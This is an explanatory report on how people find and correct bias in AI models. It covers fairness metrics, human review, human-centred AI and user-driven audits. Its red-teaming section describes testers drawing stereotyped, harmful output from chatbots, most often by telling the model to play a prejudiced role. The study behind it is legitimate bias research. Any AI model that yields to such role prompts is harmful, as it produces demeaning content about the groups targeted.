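# Human-in-the-loop correction of bias in AI models

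## What bias in a model is and where people can step in

In human-in-the-loop correction of bias, people find, judge and reduce unfair differences in how AI models treat groups. While developers build a model, annotators label its training data, testers probe its outputs, and engineers change whatever produced an unfair result. Once the model is in use, a loan officer, a doctor or a caseworker sees its recommendation and decides whether to follow it.

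Statisticians call any systematic distortion a bias, as opposed to random error, which evens out over many cases. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds legal and social senses to this statistical one. In this report, *bias* means a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a model treats or scores people of different groups. A mortgage model's lower scores for heavily indebted applicants are probably justified, even where one age group carries more debt, but the model is biased if it scores two equally reliable applicants differently because of their age.

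A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, gender or nationality, on which the law or ethics restricts different treatment. Deleting it from the data usually leaves the same information in other variables. A *proxy* is a variable, such as a postcode, that is permitted in itself but gives information about a protected attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call deletion "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of proxies. Deletion also removes the column auditors need to compare groups.

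### How bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use two invented cases to show why "biased data" is too loose a diagnosis. In the first, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds photographs of women, and the gap shrinks because the detector had lacked examples. In the second, a colleague has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable. He also adds many more records of women, but nothing changes, because the model learned from human assessors' ratings and the added ratings came from the same source, with the same bias.

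The simplest case of bias comes from gaps in the data. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even complete and accurate data can reflect inequality. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and someone has to decide whether the results of an image search for "CEO" should match that figure.

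Labels can introduce bias when developers cannot measure what they care about and use a proxy instead. For example, police data record arrests rather than crimes, and the same conduct leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that officers patrol more heavily. Design choices can also introduce bias, such as using one model for everyone. Blood markers for diabetes differ across ethnic groups and genders, so a single model may not work well for any group. A poor choice of test set can then hide the failure. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so commercial systems could fail on them with little effect on their overall scores. Finally, people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, as when courts let a score built to predict reoffending influence the length of a sentence.

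### Three fairness metrics and one bank

A *fairness metric* turns one idea of fair treatment into a number that people can measure on a model's outputs. The three below apply to a model that either selects or rejects each person. The *true positive rate* is the share of suitable people whom the model selects, and the *false positive rate* is the share of unsuitable people whom it selects. For a lender, "suitable" means that the applicant repays. With P standing for "the proportion of", and the vertical bar for "among", the metrics are:

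- Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity: P(selected | group a) = P(selected | group b).
- Equal true positive rates, or equal opportunity: P(selected | repays, group a) = P(selected | repays, group b).
- Equal error rates, or equalized odds: the previous equation must hold, and so must P(selected | does not repay, group a) = P(selected | does not repay, group b).

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of an invented bank that receives more mortgage applications than its staff can investigate, so it uses a model to select the ones that go forward. The bank tests the model on 8,000 past cases. In these cases, 2,000 of the 6,000 experienced workers (33.3%) and 200 of the 2,000 young workers (10%) repaid on time. These percentages are the groups' *base rates*. The table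 shows three models the bank might end up using.

| Model | Group | Repaid: selected / rejected | Did not repay: selected / rejected | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | Experienced | 1,400 / 600 | 1,200 / 2,800 | 43.3% | 70% | 30% |
| Equal errors | Young | 140 / 60 | 540 / 1,260 | 34.0% | 70% | 30% |
| Equal selection | Experienced | 1,400 / 600 | 400 / 3,600 | 30.0% | 70% | 10% |
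| Equal selection | Young | 140 / 60 | 460 / 1,340 | 30.0% | 70% | 25.6% |
| Lottery | Experienced | 600 / 1,400 | 1,200 / 2,800 | 30.0% | 30% | 30% |
| Lottery | Young | 60 / 140 | 540 / 1,260 | 30.0% | 30% | 30% |

Among people who repaid, the equal-errors model selects 1,400 of 2,000 experienced workers and 140 of 200 young ones, which is 70% in both groups. Among people who did not repay, it selects 1,200 of 4,000 and 540 of 1,800, which is 30% in both. So it satisfies equal true positive rates and equal error rates. But overall it selects 2,600 of 6,000 experienced workers (43.3%) and only 680 of 2,000 young ones (34%). The *selection gap*, the difference between two groups' rates of receiving the favourable outcome, is 9.3 percentage points. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb for hiring: a selection rate below four-fifths of the best-treated group's rate generally counts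 as evidence of adverse impact. The young workers' rate is 78% of the experienced workers' rate, so the model would fail that test even though its error rates are equal.

The cause is arithmetic. A group's selection rate is always

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

If two groups share the same true and false positive rates, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

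selection gap = difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

For the bank, the gap is 23.3 points × 0.4, or 9.3 points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the true and false positive rates are equal. When the two positive rates are equal, the model selects people who will repay at the same rate as people who will not. The lottery model does this and satisfies all three metrics, but the bank would do just as well by selecting applicants at random with a fixed probability.

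The equal-selection model closes the gap in another way and also keeps the true positive rates equal, so a model can satisfy both metrics at once. But a young worker who will not repay is then two and a half times as likely to be selected as an experienced worker who will not. Whether that is a harm depends on what being selected leads to. A mortgage that someone cannot repay may ruin the borrower, while an unsuitable candidate who is invited to a job interview loses an afternoon.

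Each of these metrics has a weakness. Equal selection rates can be checked without a record of who would have repaid, which Bargh and colleagues say explains the metric's popularity in legal and professional frameworks. But Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. The two error-based metrics allow a perfect predictor, but they rely on the recorded outcome being correct. Repayment is fairly objective, but whether someone is a "good employee" is often a manager's opinion, and a model can reproduce a biased opinion with equal error rates across groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring case in which researchers resampled the data until base rates matched. The usual measures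 then showed parity, but data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

The best-known clash between metrics concerned COMPAS, a tool that gives US courts a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant the same thing in both groups: equal shares of people with that score went on to reoffend. Both were right. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the equation that connects the two claims:

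false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true positive rate,

where p is the base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend. In the COMPAS data the base rates were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. Put those into p / (1 − p), hold the other terms equal, and the false positive rate for Black defendants comes out about 1.6 times as high. (The "positive" label is the harmful one here, so the false positives are the people wronged.)

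*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of metrics can certify a model as fair. Each metric compares one average across the groups, and if the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference, even when base rates are equal. Many of those differences may be justified by the task, however, so finding one does not by itself show that a model is unfair. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that much of the conflict between fairness measures comes from requiring exact equality. With a small margin of error, many models come close to satisfying equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal predictive values together, even when base rates differ moderately. Similarly, under the bank's formula, if the base rates were 3 points apart instead of 23, the selection gap would be 1.2 points, which few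 people would dispute. With base rates as far apart as the bank's, somebody has to choose which fairness measure to prioritize.

### Where a person can act

That choice is one of six points where people can address bias between the first data and the last decision. The bank's model goes through all six.

*Labelling and rating* come early. The bank can take its labels from repayment records, but a hiring model or a filter for abusive posts needs people to label examples as good or bad, and chatbot developers train their models on people's ratings of answers. The model learns what counts as a right answer from the people who make these judgements.

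*Choosing the fairness criterion* should come before tuning the model, because the criterion determines which model in the table counts as the improvement. People will disagree about the criterion. Suresh and Guttag note that in predictive policing, officers may care most about not missing dangerous people, while residents may care most about not being flagged by mistake.

*Editing the data or the model* can mean collecting more records, giving some records more weight, adding a fairness constraint to training, or leaving the trained model alone and setting different cut-off scores for different groups. A repair can fail if it targets the wrong problem, as it did when the hiring engineer edited the sample but the fault was in the labels.

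*Auditing* means testing the model's behaviour group by group. Developers can do it before release. Users, journalists or affected people can do it afterwards, often without seeing inside the model, as ProPublica did using only scores and outcomes.

Most people think of a human in the loop as someone *reviewing individual decisions*. A *reviewer* sees the model's recommendation and makes or approves the decision, and an *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. How much bias a reviewer can remove depends on which cases they receive. The bank's staff investigate only selected applications. Under the equal-errors model, they could in principle catch all 1,740 selected applicants who will not repay, but they never see the 660 reliable applicants whom the model rejected, so they cannot correct those rejections at this stage.

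*Monitoring outcomes* continues for as long as the model is in use, because applicants and the ways staff use the scores change. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends appeal routes and anonymous reporting channels because affected people notice failures that developers and auditors miss. The bank especially needs these because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its next training set will contain outcomes only for people approved under the current model.

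### In the loop, on the loop

*Human in the loop* describes any arrangement in which a person's input is part of training a model or of each decision the model supports. The term covers both an annotator and a judge who is given a risk score, though they have little else in common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields where the person had different roles. In aviation the person had to prevent accidents, in work on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback from which the model could learn.

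With a *human on the loop*, the system runs by itself, and a person monitors it and steps in only when something looks wrong. With a human in the loop, the decision waits for the person. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give examples from clinical trials. A researcher who checks the model's choice of participants is in the loop. If a model processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on only those it cannot handle, the person who receives them is on the loop. A bias that appears only across thousands of cases, like the bank's selection gap, is easier to see on a monitor's chart than in any one file, while an injustice to one applicant is easier to see in that applicant's file. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI also list *human in command*, which Kandikatla and Radeljić describe as people keeping ultimate authority over the system.

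A person in either position may still fail to correct anything, and Schwartz and colleagues warn against assuming that human control or awareness will remedy bias. Reviewers respond to a model's advice in three recurring ways. *Over-reliance*, also called automation bias, is following a recommendation that the reviewer should have rejected. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a model's advice more readily than its quality warrants. *Selective adherence* is following advice when it agrees with one's own preferences or stereotypes and rejecting it otherwise. A reviewer who does this can override the model often and appear independent, yet make the decisions more biased than the model's own.

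## What human-centred AI means and why people are expected to correct bias

Designers and lawmakers often expect people to correct bias, even though reviewers can also add to it. Much of this expectation comes from *human-centred AI*, a design philosophy whose supporters want AI systems to strengthen people's abilities and remain under their control. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, compares its rise to that of human-centred design, which developed in the 1980s in response to companies building computers mainly for experts. Stanford University opened the first institute for human-centred AI in 2018.

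### Control and automation as separate axes

In early 1997 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, as he recalls in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Maes wanted software agents that would know a user's interests and so could take the initiative, while Shneiderman wanted software that people could understand and direct.

Shneiderman's later framework, set out in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), responds to a list of ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, which puts that person in the loop. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, which is closer to being on the loop. Each step up the list gives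 the person less control. Shneiderman rejects this trade-off and puts control and automation on two separate axes, so that a system can be high on both.

He illustrates the idea with four ways of giving pain relief in hospital. A simple drip, low on both axes, delivers a fixed amount of morphine. A more automated machine chooses doses from sensor data, although no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for each dose, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The fourth, high on both axes, keeps the trigger but uses machine learning to set a suitable dose, and the device explains its limits. Staff in a control centre watch hundreds of these pumps and review their audit trails, the records of what each pump and its user did. A similar lending system might let loan officers question and change a score,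 record their reasons, and send every branch's selection rates to a separate team.

Shneiderman warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. To prevent excessive human control, trains have speed limiters and self-cleaning ovens lock their doors. In lending, one comparable limit would be to require a second signature before an officer rejects someone the model has selected. Shneiderman recommends bias testing, audit trails and independent oversight, but leaves actionable guidelines on fairness to others. He also says objective measures of control still need to be developed, so designers have to judge for themselves whether a reviewer's control is "high".

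### What else the phrase covers

Xu's framework, first published in 2019, is a triangle of technology, human factors and ethics, with human control under human factors and fairness under ethics. Xu expects a project that neglects ethics to risk harming people, one that neglects human factors to struggle for adoption, and one that neglects technology to lack innovation and scale. In later work with Gao, Xu argues that the organisation, the wider network of systems and society should be "in the loop" as well as the individual reviewer, because a well-designed system can still fail through faults in its surroundings. For instance, a bank with an excellent review screen might set sales targets that leave officers no time to use it.

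Xu accepts that human-centred principles can conflict, and gives the example of privacy and personalisation. Human control can also conflict with fairness. An officer who overrides a sound recommendation out of prejudice is exercising the control that one principle protects, but violating another principle that forbids discrimination.

In their 2023 review of the research, Capel and Brereton found considerable ambiguity about what it means to design and evaluate human-centred AI. According to Xu, they analysed more than 250 studies and found four main themes: explainable AI, human-centred design and evaluation, teamwork between people and AI, and ethical AI. In *Defining Human-Centered AI* (2023), Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou identified augmentation and control as very important concepts. Their fuller review, *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (2025), sorts the elements of human-centred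 AI into purposes, values and properties. The purposes include automation as well as augmentation, which suggests that a system can be human-centred without a person approving every decision.

In 2025, Desolda and colleagues tried to condense the literature into a single definition, which Xu quotes. Under this definition, developers of a human-centred system involve users in designing, developing and evaluating it, and aim to improve users' performance and satisfaction in specified tasks. The system must also be reliable, safe and trustworthy.

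### Users' needs, control and shared power

Writers on human-centred AI often treat three aims as one: designing for users' needs, keeping people in control of decisions, and giving affected people some power over the design. Each aim leads to a different way of correcting bias.

*Designing for users' needs* is the aim closest to Desolda and colleagues' definition. Developers look for bias by having varied people try the system. Xu and Gao (2023), in *Enabling Human-Centered AI*, recommend that users help collect data and test algorithms to avoid biased output. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, recommends repeated user testing while developers train and tune a model. This approach suits the smile detector from Suresh and Guttag's example, because the women whose smiles it misses are among its users and would probably notice. But the invented bank's users are its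 loan officers, who may find the model quick and clear even though it passes over reliable young applicants who never use the software.

*Keeping people in control of decisions* means that somebody can always step in. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, require that a human-centred agent not be fully autonomous and that its inputs include some way of detecting that a person wants to stop it. They give granting a mortgage as a clear case of an action that matters to people. With this kind of control, reviewers correct bias case by case, through overrides. But Serafini and colleagues rightly treat avoiding unfair bias as a separate requirement, because a person can stop a decision for good or bad reasons.

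*Sharing power over the design* involves *stakeholders*, meaning anyone who uses a system or is affected by its decisions, with or without technical training. Applicants could help to choose the bank's fairness metric, or argue that it should not rank people by model at all. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) gives a philosophical basis for sharing power. It draws on Hannah Arendt's view that human life is essentially political and recommends that discussions of human-centred AI take this into account. Sharing power takes time, and taking part does not by itself give people power. If the bank invites young workers to test its model but then decides alone what to change, the workers have only supplied data.

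The three aims can conflict. Loan officers might want fewer warnings because each one slows them down, while applicants want the bank to check every rejection. A panel of applicants might vote to take discretion away from officers because they trust a published rule more. Sharing power over the design would then reduce human control over individual decisions.

### The argument for human correction

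The case for placing a reviewer between the model and the decision rests on four premises:

1. Whether a difference in treatment is unfair depends on the context.
2. People can recognise unfairness in the case before them.
3. They have the information, time and authority to act on it.
4. Their own biases are smaller than the model's, or differ from the model's in a way that helps to correct them.

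If all four hold, decisions that a person reviews should be less biased than the model's decisions alone.

The premise about context is mostly conceptual, because measuring a model's outputs cannot show which differences the task justifies. Suppose the bank's staff perfectly reviewed the applicants selected by the equal-errors model and rejected all 1,740 who would not repay. They would remove 1,200 of the 6,000 experienced workers and 540 of the 2,000 young ones. The selection rate would fall from 43.3% to 23.3% for experienced workers and from 34% to 7% for young ones, so the gap would grow from 9.3 points to 16.3. The outcome would be much less fair by the standard of equal selection rates, but it would still meet the standard of equal error rates, because both groups would keep a true positive rate of 70% and now have a false positive rate of zero.

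However, the bank could choose between these criteria once, when it sets its rules, and apply that choice to thousands of cases without having a person read every file.

People can recognise unfairness only if they see the information that reveals it. A reviewer who sees only one applicant's file cannot tell whether the model selects one group less often than another, or whether it treated a similar applicant differently. The file can reveal a mistake about that applicant, such as a low score for a break in employment that was in fact parental leave, but only experiments can show how often reviewers notice such mistakes.

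Whether reviewers have information, time and authority is an empirical question and will vary between workplaces. They may have one without the others. The Boeing pilots were in command of the aircraft but did not know about the system they needed to override, while a loan officer might have a complete file but only four minutes to read it. Shneiderman sees some hope in medicine, law and finance, where decision makers may have time to reflect, consult colleagues or look further into a recommendation, although their employers still have to allow them that time.

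The premise about people's own biases is also empirical. Researchers can test whether reviewers are less biased than the model by measuring both on the same cases. It is harder to show that a different bias helps, because opposite biases can cancel out in the group figures without anyone being treated more fairly. Staff who distrusted experienced workers could close the equal-errors model's selection gap by rejecting 560 of the 2,600 it selected. If they chose those 560 at random, about 300 of the people they rejected would have repaid. A reviewer with different biases improves decisions only if they are right where the model is wrong and override it mainly in those cases.

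### Can people correct what people caused?

Supporters of human-centred AI trace biased outputs to human data, developers' choices and the way people use the results, and then recommend more human involvement. Critics who draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault find this argument circular. They see sorting people into categories as the deeper problem. They are also wary of putting "the human" at the centre, because people have used definitions of the human to exclude others, and because a purely human focus leaves out other species. Finally, they doubt the contrast with "machine-centred" AI, since nobody claims to be building it.

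Defenders can reply that people do not all share the same biases. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, more ratings from the same source changed nothing, but ratings from assessors without that prejudice might have. The charge of circularity is therefore strongest when the people correcting the model resemble the people who biased it. Defenders can also point out that auditors need group categories to detect a selection gap. This need justifies using categories to check a model, but it does not justify every category a model might use to decide how to treat someone.

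In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues that AI is necessarily human-centred. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a technology appears to perform some human cognitive labour, which includes relationships with an abacus or an alarm clock. The kind of relationship matters because *enhancement* builds people's skills, *replacement* leaves those skills unaffected, and *displacement* erodes them and hides the human work on which the technology depends. The same device can affect people differently. For example, a calculator saves an adult time but can stop a child from learning to add.

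On this view, a model that sorts files for loan officers might enhance their judgement if they still read the files. Officers who approve scores without reading the files lose practice at assessing applicants and may become worse at recognising unfair scores. Guest's point about hidden work also applies to bias in labels. Correcting the biased hiring model requires knowing who its human assessors were and how they made their ratings.

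Defenders can accept much of this. Guest quotes a definition from IBM researchers, who want AI to amplify people's abilities rather than displace them. But amplifying the user's abilities does not guarantee fair treatment for anyone else. An officer could get better at the job while using a model that still disadvantages young applicants.

### The charge of humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the reassurance people take from the phrase "human in the loop". They use the term *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for language that puts an AI system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. A company does this if it advertises a human reviewer who has no evident effect on decisions.

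Their argument starts with remotely controlled robots. Information travels from the robot's sensors to a person, and instructions travel back to its motors, forming a loop. Most decision systems have no such return path, because their data come from many sources and the outcome does not routinely go back to them. The bank has no return path for the applicants it rejects. Wilson and colleagues accept the word "loop" for training in which people's feedback repeatedly improves a model, but they point out that such training is for learning, not oversight.

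They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI working together performed significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on creative ones. It also reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI was not. The review undermines the assumption that adding a person always helps, but it does not show what happens to bias, because it measured overall performance rather than differences between groups. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is also a demanding standard. A bank with too few staff to assess every application unaided needs to know whether its officers improve on the model alone, which they could do even if the combination performs worse than the best officer.

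Organisations may have reasons to keep a reviewer who achieves little. Wilson and colleagues note that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so adding a nominal reviewer may exempt a system from those rights. They also cite Green's warning that oversight policies can legitimise flawed government algorithms.

Defenders of human review can answer the charge with details and evidence. Wilson and colleagues ask who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. The bank could report, for example, that an officer spends 20 minutes on each selected file, that officers overrode 6% of recommendations last quarter, and how those overrides changed the selection gap and the error rates. Shneiderman's audit trails and independent oversight would help outsiders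 check such a report.

Another reply, from Serafini and colleagues, is that the right to intervene rests on respect for human autonomy, a principle in the European Commission's ethics guidelines. On this view, people should be able to stop a machine's decision whether or not they would decide more fairly themselves. Reviewers still need the time and authority to intervene, and a bank that keeps them for this reason alone would need a separate safeguard against bias.

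## Finding bias through audits by users, affected groups and hired testers

An audit can supply that separate safeguard. The auditor repeatedly feeds inputs to a model and draws conclusions from the outputs. Such tests have exposed harmful behaviour in search engines, hiring algorithms and computer vision systems, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022).

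### A paired test, step by step

An audit usually starts with a suspicion. Suppose a bank has a language model read each mortgage application and answer "forward" or "reject", and several people in their twenties tell a consumer group that the bank turned them down. The group suspects that the model is more likely to reject applicants because they are young.

The group writes 200 short applications with varied jobs, incomes and debts, and makes two copies of each that differ only in the applicant's age, 24 or 44. It gives both applicants three years in their current job, because a difference in experience could explain a difference in the answers. Both want a 20-year mortgage, which even the older applicant could repay before retiring. The group submits each copy in a new conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next, and records the model's version and the date.

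| Model's answers to the two copies | Applications |
|---|---|
| Forwards both | 90 |
| Rejects both | 70 |
| Forwards only the 44-year-old | 30 |
| Forwards only the 24-year-old | 10 |

The model forwards 120 of the older applicants (60%) and 100 of the younger ones (50%), a selection gap of 10 percentage points. To judge whether the gap is real, the group looks at the 40 applications on which the answers differ. Some would differ even if the two copies were identical, because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, but random variation should favour each age about 20 times. Here the answers favour the older applicant 30 times and the younger one 10 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 450 audits. If an audit of only 20 applications found the same proportions, the split would be three to one, and chance alone would produce one at least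 that uneven five times in eight.

The group still has to argue that the task does not justify the difference in the answers. It fixed the job history and the mortgage term in advance to support that argument. It then sends the bank or a regulator the paired applications, the answers and an account of who loses out.

Race and gender are harder to vary than age. Testers often change the applicant's name, but a name can also suggest social class or religion, so they need several names for each group.

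### Ordinary users as auditors

People often run looser versions of this test while using a product. Researchers call this *everyday algorithm auditing*. To study how people do it, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues recruited 23 participants aged 20 to 64 for *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022). In hour-long interviews, the participants searched Google Images for subjects on which the researchers expected biased results, such as a librarian, a thug and a wedding, and then tried searches of their own. Over the next 14 days, they recorded suspicious behaviour in any online system they used. Some later met in small groups to examine the reports.

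The participants submitted 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. They also noticed things the researchers had not planned for. The researchers had picked the wedding search partly because its results lacked same-sex couples, and many participants pointed out that disabled people were missing too.

The total is a count of suspected biases, not confirmed ones. The researchers paid $5 per report, up to $30, and encouraged people to submit cases they were unsure about. Only 84 reports included any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was responsible. One group discussing a report that YouTube kept recommending game-design videos by and for men wanted to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether personalised advertising was on. Without those facts, they could not tell whether the system was biased or was responding to one person's habits.

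### From complaints to a bounty at Twitter

The best-known everyday audit began in September 2020, when Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted test pictures, and other users replied with supporting or contrary examples. The crops came from a *saliency model*, which its developers had trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict which part of a picture will draw the eye.

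Twitter's researchers then spent eight months investigating, Tech Brew (2021) reported. Their study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), partly confirmed the users' suspicion. The model favoured lighter-skinned people, but it also favoured women. Yee, one of the researchers, called the work "pretty limited in scope" because it had reduced race to Black and white. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped in its main mobile feed. It stopped using the model for cropping instead of trying to repair it, because it had decided that people should choose how to crop a picture.

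On 30 July 2021 Twitter opened the model to outsiders through a *bias bounty*, a contest that pays people for finding bias, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Entrants received the model and the cropping code and designed their own tests. Tech Brew reported prize money of $7,000. Judges scored the entrants' explanations of harm as well as their code, and awarded different points for different kinds of harm.

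The entrants ranged from individuals to large companies, and some of the successful ones had no expertise in machine learning. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries. The first-place entry used altered versions of the same input, as in the bank example, and showed that the model was biased towards slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures. Another winner showed a bias towards English over Arabic script in memes, and another showed a bias towards emojis with lighter skin. Other entries dealt with veterans, religious groups and disabled people, none of whom Twitter's own study had covered.

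Contestants had little left to fix, because Twitter was already abandoning automatic cropping. The company said it would use the contest's scoring rubric in its internal risk assessments, and it warned that other developers' models trained on the same public eye-movement data might have the same biases. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that the company had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. Opening the algorithm that arranges users' timelines would have been much more significant. The five winners received only $1,400 on average, which is little for skilled work.

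### Tools that help people audit

A user who suspects a problem with a content filter would normally have to label thousands of comments to test it. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that reduces the work to about 20 labels. The researchers tried it on Perspective API, a model that gives online comments a toxicity score, an estimate of how abusive they are. News publishers have used these scores to reject comments or send them to a moderator.

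Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains the procedure. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Many of the comments are borderline, where opinions differ most. The tool then trains a personal model in about 30 seconds, using these ratings and those other people gave when Perspective's developers built its training data. The model predicts how the auditor would rate a much larger collection of comments. The auditor then picks a topic, sees where Perspective differs from the predicted ratings, reads the comments and writes a report. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

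Seventeen people without technical training found problems that experts had already documented, and some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and penalised slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. The auditors disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when a comment used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. IndieLabel shows developers such disagreements but cannot settle them. Its predicted ratings can also be wrong, so an auditor needs to read the comments behind an apparent disagreement before reporting it.

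According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, and customers will get no direct help moving to another system. Publishers that choose a replacement will need a new audit, because the replacement may have different biases.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for auditing image generators. It helps users compare outputs and report what they find in a structured way, and lets other users discuss and check the findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a field study lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures that had gone unnoticed, and AI practitioners considered the users' reports specific enough to act on.

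Newer tools give part of the work to AI agents. Park and colleagues had 71 students look for failures in a shopping assistant with and without AI help, in varying order. One agent suggested test prompts, a second judged whether the assistant had failed, and a third drafted the report. The division of labour would be similar in a bias audit, although the failures in this study were not specifically social biases. With AI help, 51 of 310 attempts succeeded (16.5%), compared with 11 of 248 without it (4.4%). The students also tried a wider range of approaches with help, although six said that the suggestions had influenced their later prompts.

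The judging agent was less useful. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, far more than the 51 that the researchers counted as successful. The students chose the same type of failure as the agent in 96% of the flagged cases, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. An audit like this may involve much less human judgement than readers would expect from the number of auditors.

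### Red-teaming for stereotypes

In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a system behave badly. AI companies employ expert teams to do this before release, but experts may not recognise a stereotype that has never been applied to them. For this reason, Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, a group that many employers and families regard as inferior, for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026). Each received $38 for a session that included 45 minutes of testing. Most chose to test ChatGPT, and others tested Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity.

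The participants made 82 attempts and judged that 52 had produced harmful output. They often based prompts on their own experiences. One had been told that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, so he asked ChatGPT to imagine such a parent interviewing a graduate of a regional university and then talking to a friend about the tutor. Telling the model to adopt a prejudiced role was the most common tactic, and it worked in 26 of 37 attempts.

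A model that can write a prejudiced character on request has learned the stereotype, but it may not apply it when giving advice. A paired test would better show whether it does. Testers could submit two copies of a tutor's CV that differ only in the university, one in Seoul and the other regional, and compare the model's ratings.

Participants also reported more distress after the task than before it, and they thought others valued their group less. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of reading insults from the effect of a demanding task. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and they provided monitoring and a rest break, so an exercise without these precautions might do more harm. Many participants nevertheless wanted more time,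 and some felt that they were protecting others.

Larger exercises recruit hundreds of people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which 457 people enrolled to test the safeguards of three language models. Any adult living in the United States could enrol. A challenge organised in Singapore focused on multilingual and multicultural bias across nine countries and languages. Testers from many countries help find this kind of bias, since the stereotype about Korean universities would mean little to most American testers.

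### What auditors overlook

Auditors' experience affects where they look and what they regard as bias. In the study by DeVos and colleagues, eleven participants referred to their own identity when explaining what they noticed. One described herself as plus-size and saw that pictures of "a group of people" lacked larger bodies. When participants searched for "beautiful woman", one thought every race was represented, while many others complained of too little racial diversity. Some treated the results as evidence about the world. One saw mostly women in a set of pictures and concluded, "I guess it's a predominantly women's field."

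Volunteers are also unlikely to represent everyone a system affects. No one who applied to that study described themselves as very conservative, and it had half as many men as women even though the researchers invited every man who applied. A bias that mainly harms people who do not volunteer could go undetected through many such audits.

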